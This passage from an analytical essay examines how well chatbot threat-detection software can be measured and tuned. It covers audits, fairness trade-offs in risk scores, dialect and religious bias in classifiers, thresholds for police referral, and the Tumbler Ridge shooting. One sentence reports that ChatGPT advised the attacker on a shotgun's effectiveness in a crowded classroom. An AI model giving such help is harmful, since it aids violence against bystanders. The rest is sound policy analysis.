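These are averages, so a researcher who wanted to be fairly sure of getting 62 cases would have to follow more people. Under the risk-of-bias tool that Seyedsalehi and colleagues used, a validation study should have at least 100 cases, although with newer methods researchers calculate the number needed for each model.

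OpenAI has enough users for any row of the table. At a rate of one in 100,000, its 1.2 billion weekly users would include 12,000 true cases, but identifying them is hard.

A company can measure the PPV by following far fewer people, because it only needs to follow flagged users. If the PPV is about 1%, following 1,500 flagged users would measure it to within half a percentage point. But a company that did only this would learn nothing about the attackers it missed, and police interventions would still distort the result.

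### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Researchers can sometimes put an upper limit on the number of misses without finding any. If they check n random cases and find no misses, the true proportion of misses is probably no higher than 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If the proportion is p, the chance of finding no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher proportion would probably have produced at least one miss.

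Stamatis and colleagues used this rule in their audit of 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Psychologists read conversations that the auditing language model had flagged for suicidal thoughts or self-injury but Ash's own classifier had not. In September they received every such conversation that the language model had flagged at least once in four attempts, and 231 of the 276 contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. In December the researchers required three flags out of four, because the lower threshold had produced more false positives than the psychologists could keep up with.

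This procedure could not find cases that both the language model and the classifier had missed, so clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing either program's labels. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six true cases they found. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations.

The 0.5% is much less reassuring than it sounds, because it means Ash may fail to offer help in up to 0.5% of all conversations. Only 1% of the conversations in the sample were true cases, so Ash could fail in half of them and still be within the limit. The researchers say that a random sample of this size can't detect rare but serious kinds of failure. They also studied only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and these users may differ from the rest.

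The random sample is still the best part of the study, because without it the researchers would have had to assume that the language model found nearly everything.

An equivalent audit for violence would have to be much larger. If one user in 2,000 writes something threatening in a given week, as assumed earlier, a random sample of 600 users would have a 74% chance of containing no true cases. Finding 62 would take a sample of about 124,000 users. At five minutes per user, one person would need more than 10,000 hours to read the logs, or five to six years of full-time work. A large company could easily pay for that. It would then know how well its software finds threats, but not which of the people who write them become violent.

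### Better ways to measure accuracy

A company can save some of this reading by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose a company has a billion users, and in one week its software correctly flags 300,000 people who have written threats. The company splits the unflagged users into the ten million with the highest scores and the other 990 million or so, and employees read that week's chats from 5,000 people in each group. They find 50 threats in the high-scoring group and none in the other.

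Each person in the high-scoring sample represents 2,000 users, so the software missed about 100,000 threats in that group. The employees found no threats in the chats of 5,000 low-scoring users, but by the rule of three, the software could still have missed up to 594,000 threats in the whole low-scoring group. Its sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. If the employees read the chats of 100,000 low-scoring users and still found no threats, the lower figure would rise to 70%.

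Random audits intrude on privacy, because employees would read the private conversations of people who had done nothing to attract attention. Asking for consent, as Ash did, mostly solves this problem, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to volunteer. A company could instead remove names before anyone reads the conversations and forbid any use of the audit for enforcement. These rules would be hard to defend if a reader found a credible plan to kill someone, so they would need an exception for emergencies.

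To learn whether users later became violent, researchers would have to link their scores to crime records. The Swedish schizophrenia study and the Washington State study both show that researchers can follow large groups through official registers. An independent body, such as a national statistics office, could receive chatbot users' identities and scores from the company and convictions from the courts. It would match the two and publish only totals. The company would not see anyone's criminal record or need to hand over the chats, and the police would not see anyone's score.

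For the results to be meaningful, the company would have to finalize the scores before the follow-up began, so that it could not adjust the software to fit the outcomes. The researchers would have to leave out convictions for the threatening messages themselves, because a flag could lead to such a conviction and then be counted as correct. They would also miss violence that never reached a court, and users who had signed up under a false name. Many people would still object to a government office matching millions of innocent users to criminal records. A trial in one country with good registers and willing participants would be a sensible start, although it too would probably miss the most secretive attackers.

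Linkage is also the most direct way to check calibration. If the software gives each of 100,000 users a probability of 0.1%, about 100 of them should be convicted of serious violence by the end of the year, after adjusting for unreported crimes. If only ten are, the probabilities are about ten times too high, and the company can correct them. Researchers would also have to check groups of users separately, because the probabilities can be accurate overall but wrong for some groups.

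A shared register of attacks would help measure sensitivity. After each serious attack, investigators could check whether the attacker had used a chatbot. The companies would then run their current software on his old conversations and report whether it flagged them, and when. One company may know of only a handful of attackers, but several companies together could reach 62 within a few years. The register should use conversations from fixed dates, such as six months before the attack. It should also include attackers whose chats look entirely harmless, because the software would seem to catch almost everyone if the register held only cases with shocking messages.

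Publishing the outcomes of their referrals would be quicker and easier for companies than any of this. For each referral, a company could ask the police whether they found the person, what they found, whether prosecutors brought charges, and whether those charges concerned anything besides the chat. What the police find on the first visit is especially useful, because the visit can't have prevented it. If a man has already bought a rifle and photographed his former girlfriend's new address, that is evidence of preparation whether or not he would have carried out an attack. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, since the person may not have started preparing yet.

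About 200 referrals a quarter would be enough to estimate roughly what share concern people preparing an attack. If police found evidence of preparation in 40 of 200 cases, the true share would plausibly lie between 15% and 26%, which would rule out a share close to zero or close to 100%. But police would have to reply in most cases. They may be more likely to report back when they find a weapon than when they find no threat, and a low reply rate could then make the estimate too high.

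Comparing different police responses could also help to separate false alarms from prevented attacks. Police presumably don't follow up some referrals because they are too busy or have no usable address. If the people in those cases were otherwise similar to the rest, their later rate of violence would show roughly what happens when nobody intervenes. Withholding serious referrals to create such a comparison would be indefensible, but a company could randomly choose among milder responses in doubtful cases where it would not have called the police anyway.

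### What OpenAI has promised to publish

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is the next opportunity for a company to publish such figures. According to Rijo, it will describe how the company's systems learn to spot violence and similar problems, what happens after a detection, and "the effectiveness of our safeguards". It will also include anonymised examples and policy changes.

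OpenAI has not named any measures of accuracy that it will publish. It promises "meaningful findings", which, as Rijo notes, leaves the company to decide what is meaningful. Anonymised examples may help readers understand what reviewers see, but they have the same weakness as the two news stories OpenAI linked to in October.

Even a very open report could not yet measure later violence well. Someone OpenAI referred in December 2026 would have had only weeks or months to act by the time the report appeared, but Van Rootselaar attacked nearly eight months after her ban. The company could still publish how many people its software flagged, what share of those flags its reviewers upheld, how many threats a random audit found among unflagged users, and what the police told it about the referrals. It could add one-year outcomes for the same referrals in its report on the second half of 2027.

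## Unequal errors across groups

A detector's overall accuracy can hide large differences in error rates between groups of users. Software that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users overall might flag 3% of those who write in a particular dialect and 0.9% of the rest. People who ask for a fair detector may want any of three things.

**Equal calibration** means that a given score indicates the same risk in every group. For a yes-or-no flag, it means equal positive predictive value (PPV). For example, if 20% of flagged men go on to commit violence, 20% of flagged women would also have to do so.

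**Equal false positive rates** means that the software flags the same share of harmless people in every group.

**Equal false negative rates** mean a detector misses the same share of violent people in every group. The false negative rate is one minus the sensitivity.

All three sound like minimum requirements, but no real detector can meet all of them when the groups have different base rates of violence.

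### Why the demands conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for probability scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved it for yes-or-no flags. Her proof uses the formula that earlier gave the highest false positive rate compatible with a chosen PPV. With p as the base rate, it is

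false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, only the base rate p can differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose the PPV is 20% and the sensitivity is 60% in both groups, but 2% of group A and 4% of group B will commit violence.

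| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Will commit violence | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged and violent | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged but harmless | 480 | 960 |
| PPV | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 480 / 9,800 = 4.9% | 960 / 9,600 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but harmless people in group B are twice as likely to be flagged. The company could lower group B's false positive rate to 4.9% and keep the PPV at 20%, but only if sensitivity for that group fell to 29%. It would then miss 71% of the violent people in group B, compared with 40% in group A.

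When violence is rare, p / (1 − p) is almost the same as p, so the false positive rates differ by about the same factor as the base rates. If men who use a chatbot are five times as likely as women to kill someone, a detector with equal PPV and sensitivity for both groups must flag harmless men at about five times the rate of harmless women. Many people would accept that gap between men and women but not between two ethnic groups. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why they judge the two gaps differently.

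For probability scores, the counterpart to equal error rates is that violent people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should harmless people. Call these averages x and y. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judgement as well as software, so a company can't avoid the conflict by adding reviewers.

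### The COMPAS dispute

This research grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

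Both sets of figures were right. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and equal sensitivity, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Lowering their false positive rate to the white defendants' level without changing the PPV would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

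Some of the gap reflected differences in age, criminal record and current charge. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for those differences and for sex reduced the ratio to 1.7.

Chouldechova was concerned with decisions in which a high score leads to a harsher penalty. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help, and a higher false positive rate may even benefit a group in those cases. The same flag could therefore be a fair reason to show someone a crisis line but an unfair reason to call the police.

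### What recorded base rates measure

The 51% and 39% are rates of recorded reoffending, and the police fail to identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

Suppose 4% of each group commits violence in a year, but the police record half of the violent people in the first group and a quarter in the second. The recorded base rates are then 2% and 1%. Software trained on these records could learn to rate the second group half as dangerous as the first, and a calibration check against the same records would not reveal the error.

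Such errors do not always exaggerate the violence of minorities. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 US states. The police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. This was largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were black.

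Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes against black victims, and that people in over-policed neighbourhoods may be less willing to cooperate. They also cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Arrest records could therefore make a group look more or less violent than it is, depending on the offence and the place.

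Chatbot referrals could add a bias of their own. If software flags one group more often and prosecutors charge people for their messages, that group will acquire more criminal records. Software trained on those records would then rate the group as more dangerous.

### Risk tools in new populations

A risk tool can also be less accurate for a population that its developers did not study. This was the issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He objected to the prison service's use of five tools, including the VRAG and a psychopathy checklist, because their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people.

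His expert witness was Stephen Hart, one of the psychologists who made the 2007 argument about margins of error. Hart testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say whether the difference was trivial or serious. The prison service had known about this concern since 2000 and had done no research to resolve it.

Seven of the nine judges held that the service broke a law requiring "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. They did not find that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The other two judges thought the law only required the service to record test scores correctly. The majority's reasoning matters beyond prisons because Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased. It was enough that the service had a credible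 warning and did not check the tools, although it could have.

Later studies found that some tools work better than others for Indigenous people. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* describes a follow-up of men convicted of sexual crimes. The Static-99R, a version of one of the tools in Ewert's case, had an AUC of 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men. Its predicted rates of sexual reoffending were close to the Indigenous men's actual rates. The similar Static-2002R overestimated their risk, but that finding is based on only 101 Indigenous men.

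*Psychometric Properties of a Risk Tool Across Indigenous Māori and European Samples* (Coulter, Lloyd and Serin, 2023) reports that a New Zealand tool for people on release ranked Māori and European offenders equally well. But Māori reoffended at higher rates than Europeans at every score. Using the same conversion from scores to probabilities for both groups would therefore underestimate the recorded risk for Māori, overestimate it for Europeans, or both. Some of the difference in reoffending rates could come from policing.

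*Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 91 studies and 22 tools for predicting reoffending, found that most of the tools were moderately accurate for Indigenous people. But their accuracy often differed between Indigenous and white people, particularly when the tools relied on fixed facts such as criminal history.

There is less evidence for women because researchers developed most of these tools on men. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women* (Papalia, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) found that the HCR-20's historical items predicted violence well among women imprisoned for serious violence in Australia, but the study included only 79 women.

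Generalizing from any of these groups to chatbot users is a much bigger step, because most chatbot users are neither offenders nor forensic patients. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, a plan for a review of the field, notes that most research on tools for assessing violence risk has involved those two groups.

### Dialect, slang and reclaimed words

In the example of groups A and B, the unequal false positive rates came from unequal base rates. Software can also be less accurate on one group's writing. If it flags harmless members of that group twice as often without catching any more of the violent ones, its likelihood ratio for the group halves. When violence is rare, the PPV roughly halves too. Fixing this kind of error doesn't require trading one kind of fairness for another.

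The best-known early evidence comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), in which Maarten Sap and colleagues studied classifiers trained on popular collections of tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. The human labels they had learned from were part of the problem. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its dialect.

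More recent work has examined anger, which is closer to what a violence detector looks for. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion-detection software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. African American speakers of African American English labelled the tweets that had many features of the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular program, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Swearing also influenced the software more than it influenced these speakers.

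If a violence classifier had the same gap and equal sensitivity across groups, a flag would be 2.4 times weaker as evidence against a speaker of African American English. The study is limited because its tweets are more than ten years old and only three people labelled the African American English ones. Raising the threshold may not close such a gap. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity classifier and found it more likely to wrongly flag African American English at every threshold.

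The direction of the error depends on the software. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts far more often when they were in dialect, by 28 percentage points for one dialect. Another missed slightly more harmful prompts when they were in dialect. Indian English produced almost no gap. A test that added a similar amount of misspelling to ordinary prompts showed that unusual text alone did not explain the results.

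Reclaimed slurs are insults that the targeted group has adopted for friendly or proud use. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing any of three slurs, labelled by members of the relevant communities. The systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, with nearly every system scoring below chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

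Several of those models were old by the time of the study, but newer ones appear to have a related problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four recent language models 421 sentences that differed only in which of seven groups they mentioned. Most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared on these sentences. This suggests that recent models no longer treat the mention of a minority as a sign of hate, as older software often did. In the larger test set that the sentences were taken from, the differences came largely from harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which the set included for only some groups.

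In the same test, two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Their explanations tended to describe a hateful sentence about women as personal dislike, but the same sentence about another group as hatred. These statements were not threats to kill, but a violence detector that made the same mistake could dismiss a man's threats against his former girlfriend as a private quarrel, leaving women less safe.

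### Language and religion

Over half of ChatGPT's active adult users mainly write in a language other than English, so errors in other languages could affect more people than errors in any English dialect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how safety classifiers can learn to give text a higher danger score just because it is in a non-Latin script. Its developers built training data to remove this bias. A company could easily miss the bias in its overall figures if most of its test messages were in English.

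Detection software can also miss more signs of danger in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and that this varied by type of harm. That finding is about how chatbots reply, not how well software detects dangerous users.

*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites several studies in which language models associated Islam with violence and terrorism more than they did other religions. These findings are a good reason to suspect that software would over-flag Muslim users, but they don't measure how often that happens. A Muslim user who asks about jihad for a school essay and a Christian who asks about the Crusades should get the same score, and a company could easily test whether they do.

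Most tests of religious bias also vary the group a text is about rather than who wrote it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on text about eight groups. In one collection, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were, so it mislabelled at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Jewish users may well discuss antisemitism more often than others do and so encounter this error more often, but the test did not include their conversations.

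### Diagnosis, age and fiction

These studies do not measure how often software wrongly flags teenagers, autistic people, or people with psychosis or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Estimates of any gap in error rates for these groups have to rely on weaker evidence.

For people with psychosis, the conflict between fairness criteria may be unavoidable. Violent convictions were rare among patients with schizophrenia in the Swedish register study, but they are probably more common in that group than among chatbot users in general. If they were ten times as common, a detector with the same PPV and sensitivity for both groups would flag harmless patients about ten times as often as other harmless people. Software may also misclassify delusional writing, which could explain some of the mistaken flags for violent thoughts in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

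Obsessive intrusive thoughts are a clearer case. The study of new mothers found no evidence that such thoughts make violence more likely, so extra flags for these users would be false alarms. These could also be frequent, because someone terrified of his own thoughts may ask a chatbot dozens of times whether he is dangerous, and each message could trigger another.

An autistic user might write hundreds of messages about guns or shipwrecks because the subject fascinates him, or give a literal answer to a question that most people would take as a joke. A company could test with volunteers whether such messages lead to more false flags for autistic users.

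Teenagers make many threats they do not mean, as the Virginia schools found, and their slang changes faster than companies update their software. A harmless teenager may therefore look more alarming than a harmless adult. Teenagers also have parents and teachers who can check on them, which gives companies an alternative to calling the police.

There is some direct evidence that moderation filters flag fiction. *Lost in Moderation* describes an earlier study in which OpenAI's moderation filter flagged a substantial share of 3,309 plot summaries of popular television shows. The shows were suitable for television, though a language model wrote the summaries. Creative writing may also help explain why Gaggle flagged a much larger share of pupils at the Vancouver arts school than across the district, but the arts pupils may have been more distressed.

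### What the remedies give up

A company can set separate thresholds for different groups. Under the two-curve model used earlier, raising group B's threshold until its false positive rate matched group A's 4.9% would reduce group B's sensitivity from 60% to about 45%. Among 10,000 members of group B, the software would flag about 490 fewer harmless people but miss about 59 more violent ones. Group B's PPV would rise to 28% and no longer match group A's.

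Chouldechova thinks letting the PPV differ may sometimes be the best choice. But to do that, the company would have to treat two people with identical chats differently because of their race or religion, which many people would consider discrimination in itself. It would also miss more attackers, and many of their victims would probably be from group B, since people often attack relatives and neighbours.

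**Better labels** avoid this trade-off because they can make the software more accurate for the group it misreads. Dorn and colleagues set a good example by using annotators who speak the dialect. This costs more, and a few annotators can't represent everyone who speaks a dialect. Better labels also can't remove a gap that comes from different base rates of violence.

Explaining the problem in the software's instructions is easier but works less well. Wang and Song gave the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex, and the gap for women remained. When Chance and Chang told one moderation system that reclaimed slurs were acceptable, its danger scores fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hateful ones. It made fewer false alarms mostly because it had become more lenient overall, which also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

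**Local validation** means testing the software separately in each group before relying on it there, as the court expected of Canada's prison service. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that separate studies of its security-rating scale for Indigenous men, Indigenous women and other groups found that the scale predicted outcomes in every group. This scale was not among the five tools in Ewert's case, but the studies show that such testing is feasible.

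Unequal errors are harder to measure when the violence is rare. Measuring sensitivity to within ten percentage points takes about 62 true cases in each group. A group that makes up 1% of OpenAI's weekly users has 12 million members. At the American homicide rate, about 800 of them would kill someone within a year, which is more than enough cases, but at a rate of one attack per million users there would be only 12.

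Comparing false positive rates is much easier, because hardly any users will commit serious violence. Suppose software flags 2,000 of the million people in a group, and 67 of the million will kill someone. At most 67 of the flags can be right, so the false positive rate is between 0.19% and 0.2%, almost the same as the flag rate. A company could therefore use each group's flag rate to estimate its false positive rate for later violence, without learning what anyone went on to do.

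Reporting errors by group would let outsiders see such gaps. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) shows one way to present them, with a flag rate and margin of error for each group and a ratio to a reference group. Such reporting is difficult because companies generally don't record users' race, religion or diagnoses.

A company could estimate group membership from how people write. In Los Angeles, the dialect score that Dorn and colleagues used was strongly correlated with the share of African Americans in a neighbourhood (0.68). But many African Americans do not write in the dialect, and many other people use parts of it. Assigning people to the wrong group usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the software flags 2% of one group and 1% of everyone else. If only 70% of the people the company assigns to the group belong there, and 5% of the people it leaves out do too, it will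 measure rates of 1.7% and 1.05%, a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2.

Guessing from private conversations which users have psychosis would be more intrusive than guessing their dialect. A company that did so would have a list of users who are probably mentally ill, which the police or a hacker could obtain. Volunteers who state their diagnosis are a safer source of data, although they may differ from people who would never volunteer. Test messages that vary only one detail, like those in Wang and Song's study, need no information about users, but they can reveal only the problems that somebody thought to test for.

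Companies already have much of the data needed to report flag rates by language and age. OpenAI can detect the language of a conversation, and it knows which accounts parents have linked as their teenagers'. It could publish flag rates for these groups without collecting anything new.

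## Setting thresholds and handling errors

Even if a company knew exactly how often its flags were right, it would still have to decide how to respond to them. If a user has a 2% chance of seriously hurting someone this year, that is a good reason to offer him a crisis line, but not a good reason for forcibly entering his home. The right threshold for each response depends on how much good the response does when the user is dangerous and how much harm it does when he is not.

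### The threshold rule

Suppose a user will attack someone with probability p. Let B be the benefit of acting if he is a true case, and C the harm of acting if he is harmless. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If a mild step, such as showing the user a helpline number, does one-thousandth as much harm to a harmless user as it does good with a dangerous one, the threshold for taking it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a needless police visit does one-twentieth as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Someone who accepts these ratios should tolerate up to 1,000 needless helpline messages, or 20 needless police visits, for each true case.

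B is smaller than the value of preventing an attack, because responses sometimes fail. Suppose preventing an attack is worth 1,000 units, a police visit prevents one attack in five, and a needless visit does 10 units of harm. B is then 200, which gives the 5% threshold. If visits prevented only one attack in 50, B would be 20 and the threshold would rise to 33%. OpenAI has published nothing that would show which success rate is closer to the truth.

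The threshold for sending the police also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a threat-assessment team could check the user's records and phone him, which would prevent 15% of attacks and do one unit of harm to a harmless person. Compared with that, sending the police would do 50 more units of good if the user is dangerous and nine more units of harm if he is not. The police visit would be the better choice only if the probability that he is dangerous were above 9/59, or about 15%. Having a good team available would therefore triple the threshold for sending the police.

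In the earlier billion-user example, 0.09% of the software's flags were right, as were about 4% of the cases that passed one human review. The first figure is just below the threshold for the mild step, and the second is just below the threshold for a police visit. But the rule applies to each person's probability, not to the average for everyone flagged. If 100 of 1,000 flagged people have a 21% risk and the other 900 have a 1% risk, the average is 3%, but the police should still visit the 100 people at higher risk.

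Worse attacks justify lower thresholds. If preventing a school shooting is worth eight times as much as preventing a single murder, the threshold for the same police visit falls from about 5% to 0.6%. But public mass attackers are more than 400 times rarer than other killers, so the lower threshold makes up for only a small part of the lower base rate.

### What suicide prevention can justify

Ross and colleagues estimated how often a model's warnings of suicide would have to be right to make acting on them cost-effective in American primary care (described in Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024, *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*). For a safety plan and phone call, at a specificity of 95%, the minimum PPV was 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for suicide deaths. At 0.8%, 124 of every 125 patients who got the plan and the call would not have attempted suicide.

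Cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes far more of a clinician's time, needed a PPV of 1.7% for attempts and 0.2% for deaths. A model could therefore be accurate enough to choose whom to phone but not whom to treat.

The required PPV of 0.8% does not apply to sending armed police. A patient can decline a safety plan, and one who would never have attempted suicide may still benefit from it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a low PPV may not be a problem if a high-risk label does no harm and the intervention has other benefits, such as fewer accidental deaths. A harmless person gains little from a police visit and may be detained. If the combined expense and harm of a visit were 50 times that of the phone call, and the visit prevented no more violence than the call, the required PPV would rise from 0.8% to about 29%.

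Even the suicide figures come from a model of costs and benefits. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

### Responses matched to risk

This table lists possible responses with a rough threshold for each, expressed as the chance of serious violence within a year. The thresholds are judgements, and someone who cares more about privacy would set them higher.

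| Response | If the user is harmless | If the user is dangerous | Use above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer replies | A novelist gets a vague answer about guns | The chatbot gives him no practical help | 0.01% |
| Crisis resources | He ignores a message | He may talk to somebody trained to calm him | 0.1% |
| Human review | A stranger reads his private messages | The reviewer may notice a plan or a named victim | 0.1% |
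| Ending the chat or pausing the account | He loses his work, or company on a bad night | He has to stop, and may cool down | 0.5% |
| Telling a parent or trusted contact | His secrets come out | Someone who knows him can talk to him and lock up the guns | 1% |
| Threat-assessment team | Strangers check his records and may phone him | The team can combine the chat with his history | 1% |
| Police | Fear, detention or injury | Officers can protect the victim and may arrest him | 5%, or 15% if a good team is available |

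By the earlier estimates, 1% to 3% of the threat writers whom software flags will commit serious violence within a year. That risk would justify every response in the table except sending the police, so a violent chat alone should rarely lead to that unless it is unusually specific. Other evidence can change the estimate a lot. A criminal record with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a 2% risk to 9%, while the risk may fall to almost nothing if the team learns that the threat is a line from a novel the user is writing.

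Safer replies inconvenience harmless users so little that a company can give them to everybody. ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar on how well a particular shotgun works in a crowded classroom, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. If the company refused such advice to all users, some thriller writers would have to do without a detail, but nobody would have to predict who is dangerous.

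The American group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked for something similar on 3 December 2026, in letters with 21 signatures to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the group wants chatbots to withhold instructions for building untraceable guns or buying a gun without a background check. It also wants a "crisis protocol" for users who show both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. Users could not get out of the protocol by saying the conversation was role-play.

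That would close an obvious loophole, but a novelist whom the software had wrongly flagged could not get out of the protocol either. A company could reduce the harm by letting the protocol expire after a day or by having an employee review the conversation.

Contacting a user's relative can be risky. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother first. A warning might have helped them protect themselves, or might have set off a confrontation. Before contacting anybody, a company should at least check whether the user has named that person as a target or described abuse by them.

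### Tired reviewers and silent users

A lower threshold sends more cases to human reviewers. Suppose software wrongly flags 0.1% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users and correctly flags 540,000 people who have written threats. At five minutes each, reading those 1.74 million cases would take 145,000 hours a week, the work of about 3,600 full-time employees. The psychologists who audited the chatbot Ash could not keep up with far fewer cases.

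Seyedsalehi and Fazel warn that many false positives can cause "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alerts seriously. A company that lowers its threshold could then catch fewer attackers. If the software flags 700 of 1,000 attackers and careful reviewers recognise 90% of them, the company finds 630. If a lower threshold flags 900 but hurried reviewers recognise only 60%, it finds 540.

The police can become overloaded too. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, points out that police already struggle with cybercrime and large volumes of digital evidence. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he expects a reporting duty to add many ambiguous referrals that officers would have to sort. If 600,000 people a week write something that reads as a threat, reporting all of them would mean nearly eight million reports a quarter from OpenAI alone,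 instead of about 200.

Diab also expects people to stop confiding in chatbots if they think anything they type could lead to a police report, but he doesn't estimate how many would stop. In 2025, roughly 1.2 million people a week had chats that showed signs of suicidal planning. If 1% of them stopped confiding in the chatbot for fear of the police, 12,000 people a week would miss whatever help it offers. Some might talk to a friend instead, which could be better for them.

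Police visits can also do harm. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI said it didn't report Van Rootselaar partly because of the danger of "over-enforcement", such as police turning up unannounced at a young person's door. The Tennessee girl's arrest over a joke shows that the danger is real, but researchers can't tell from one case how often needless interventions go badly. They would need the outcomes of all the visits, including those that ended with a short talk on the doorstep.

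### Missed cases

A ban without a referral does little to stop a determined attacker. It ends the chatbot's help on one account and may make the user reconsider, but it does not take away their guns or protect their intended victim. Van Rootselaar lost an account in June 2025 and used another. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI deactivated the first account but did not permanently block her, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

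A ban is still reasonable for a user who has broken the rules but whose risk is too low to justify a police visit. However, a ban alone removes the service without anyone checking on the user. The company could make it more useful by putting crisis contacts in the ban notice, looking harder for new accounts the user opens, and passing the most worrying cases to a threat-assessment team.

Diab gives reasons to doubt that a referral would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings. Police had gone to the home on several mental health calls, and Van Rootselaar had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Officers had also seized guns from the household, and the guns' lawful owner had petitioned to get them back. Diab concludes that the professionals closest to the case already knew far more about the risk than OpenAI did.

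The same facts also support a referral, because OpenAI knew about the chats, the police knew about the guns, and apparently nobody knew about both. Suppose that one in 500 people with a similar police history will kill someone within a year, compared with one in 15,000 in the general population, and that chats like these have a likelihood ratio of 50. The police history alone gives a risk of 0.2%, and the chats alone give 0.3%. If the two are independent, together they give 9%, which is above the 5% threshold. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two weak warnings can justify a visit when someone combines them.

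A company that reviews a missed case can reduce hindsight bias by mixing the attacker's chats with those of 200 users who had raised similar concern and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. Reviewers who have not seen the case would decide which accounts to refer. If they refer the attacker and five others, the company probably made an avoidable mistake. If they can include the attacker only by referring 150 people, the chats did not contain enough to single her out. The case may then justify more phone calls or record checks, but not 150 police visits.

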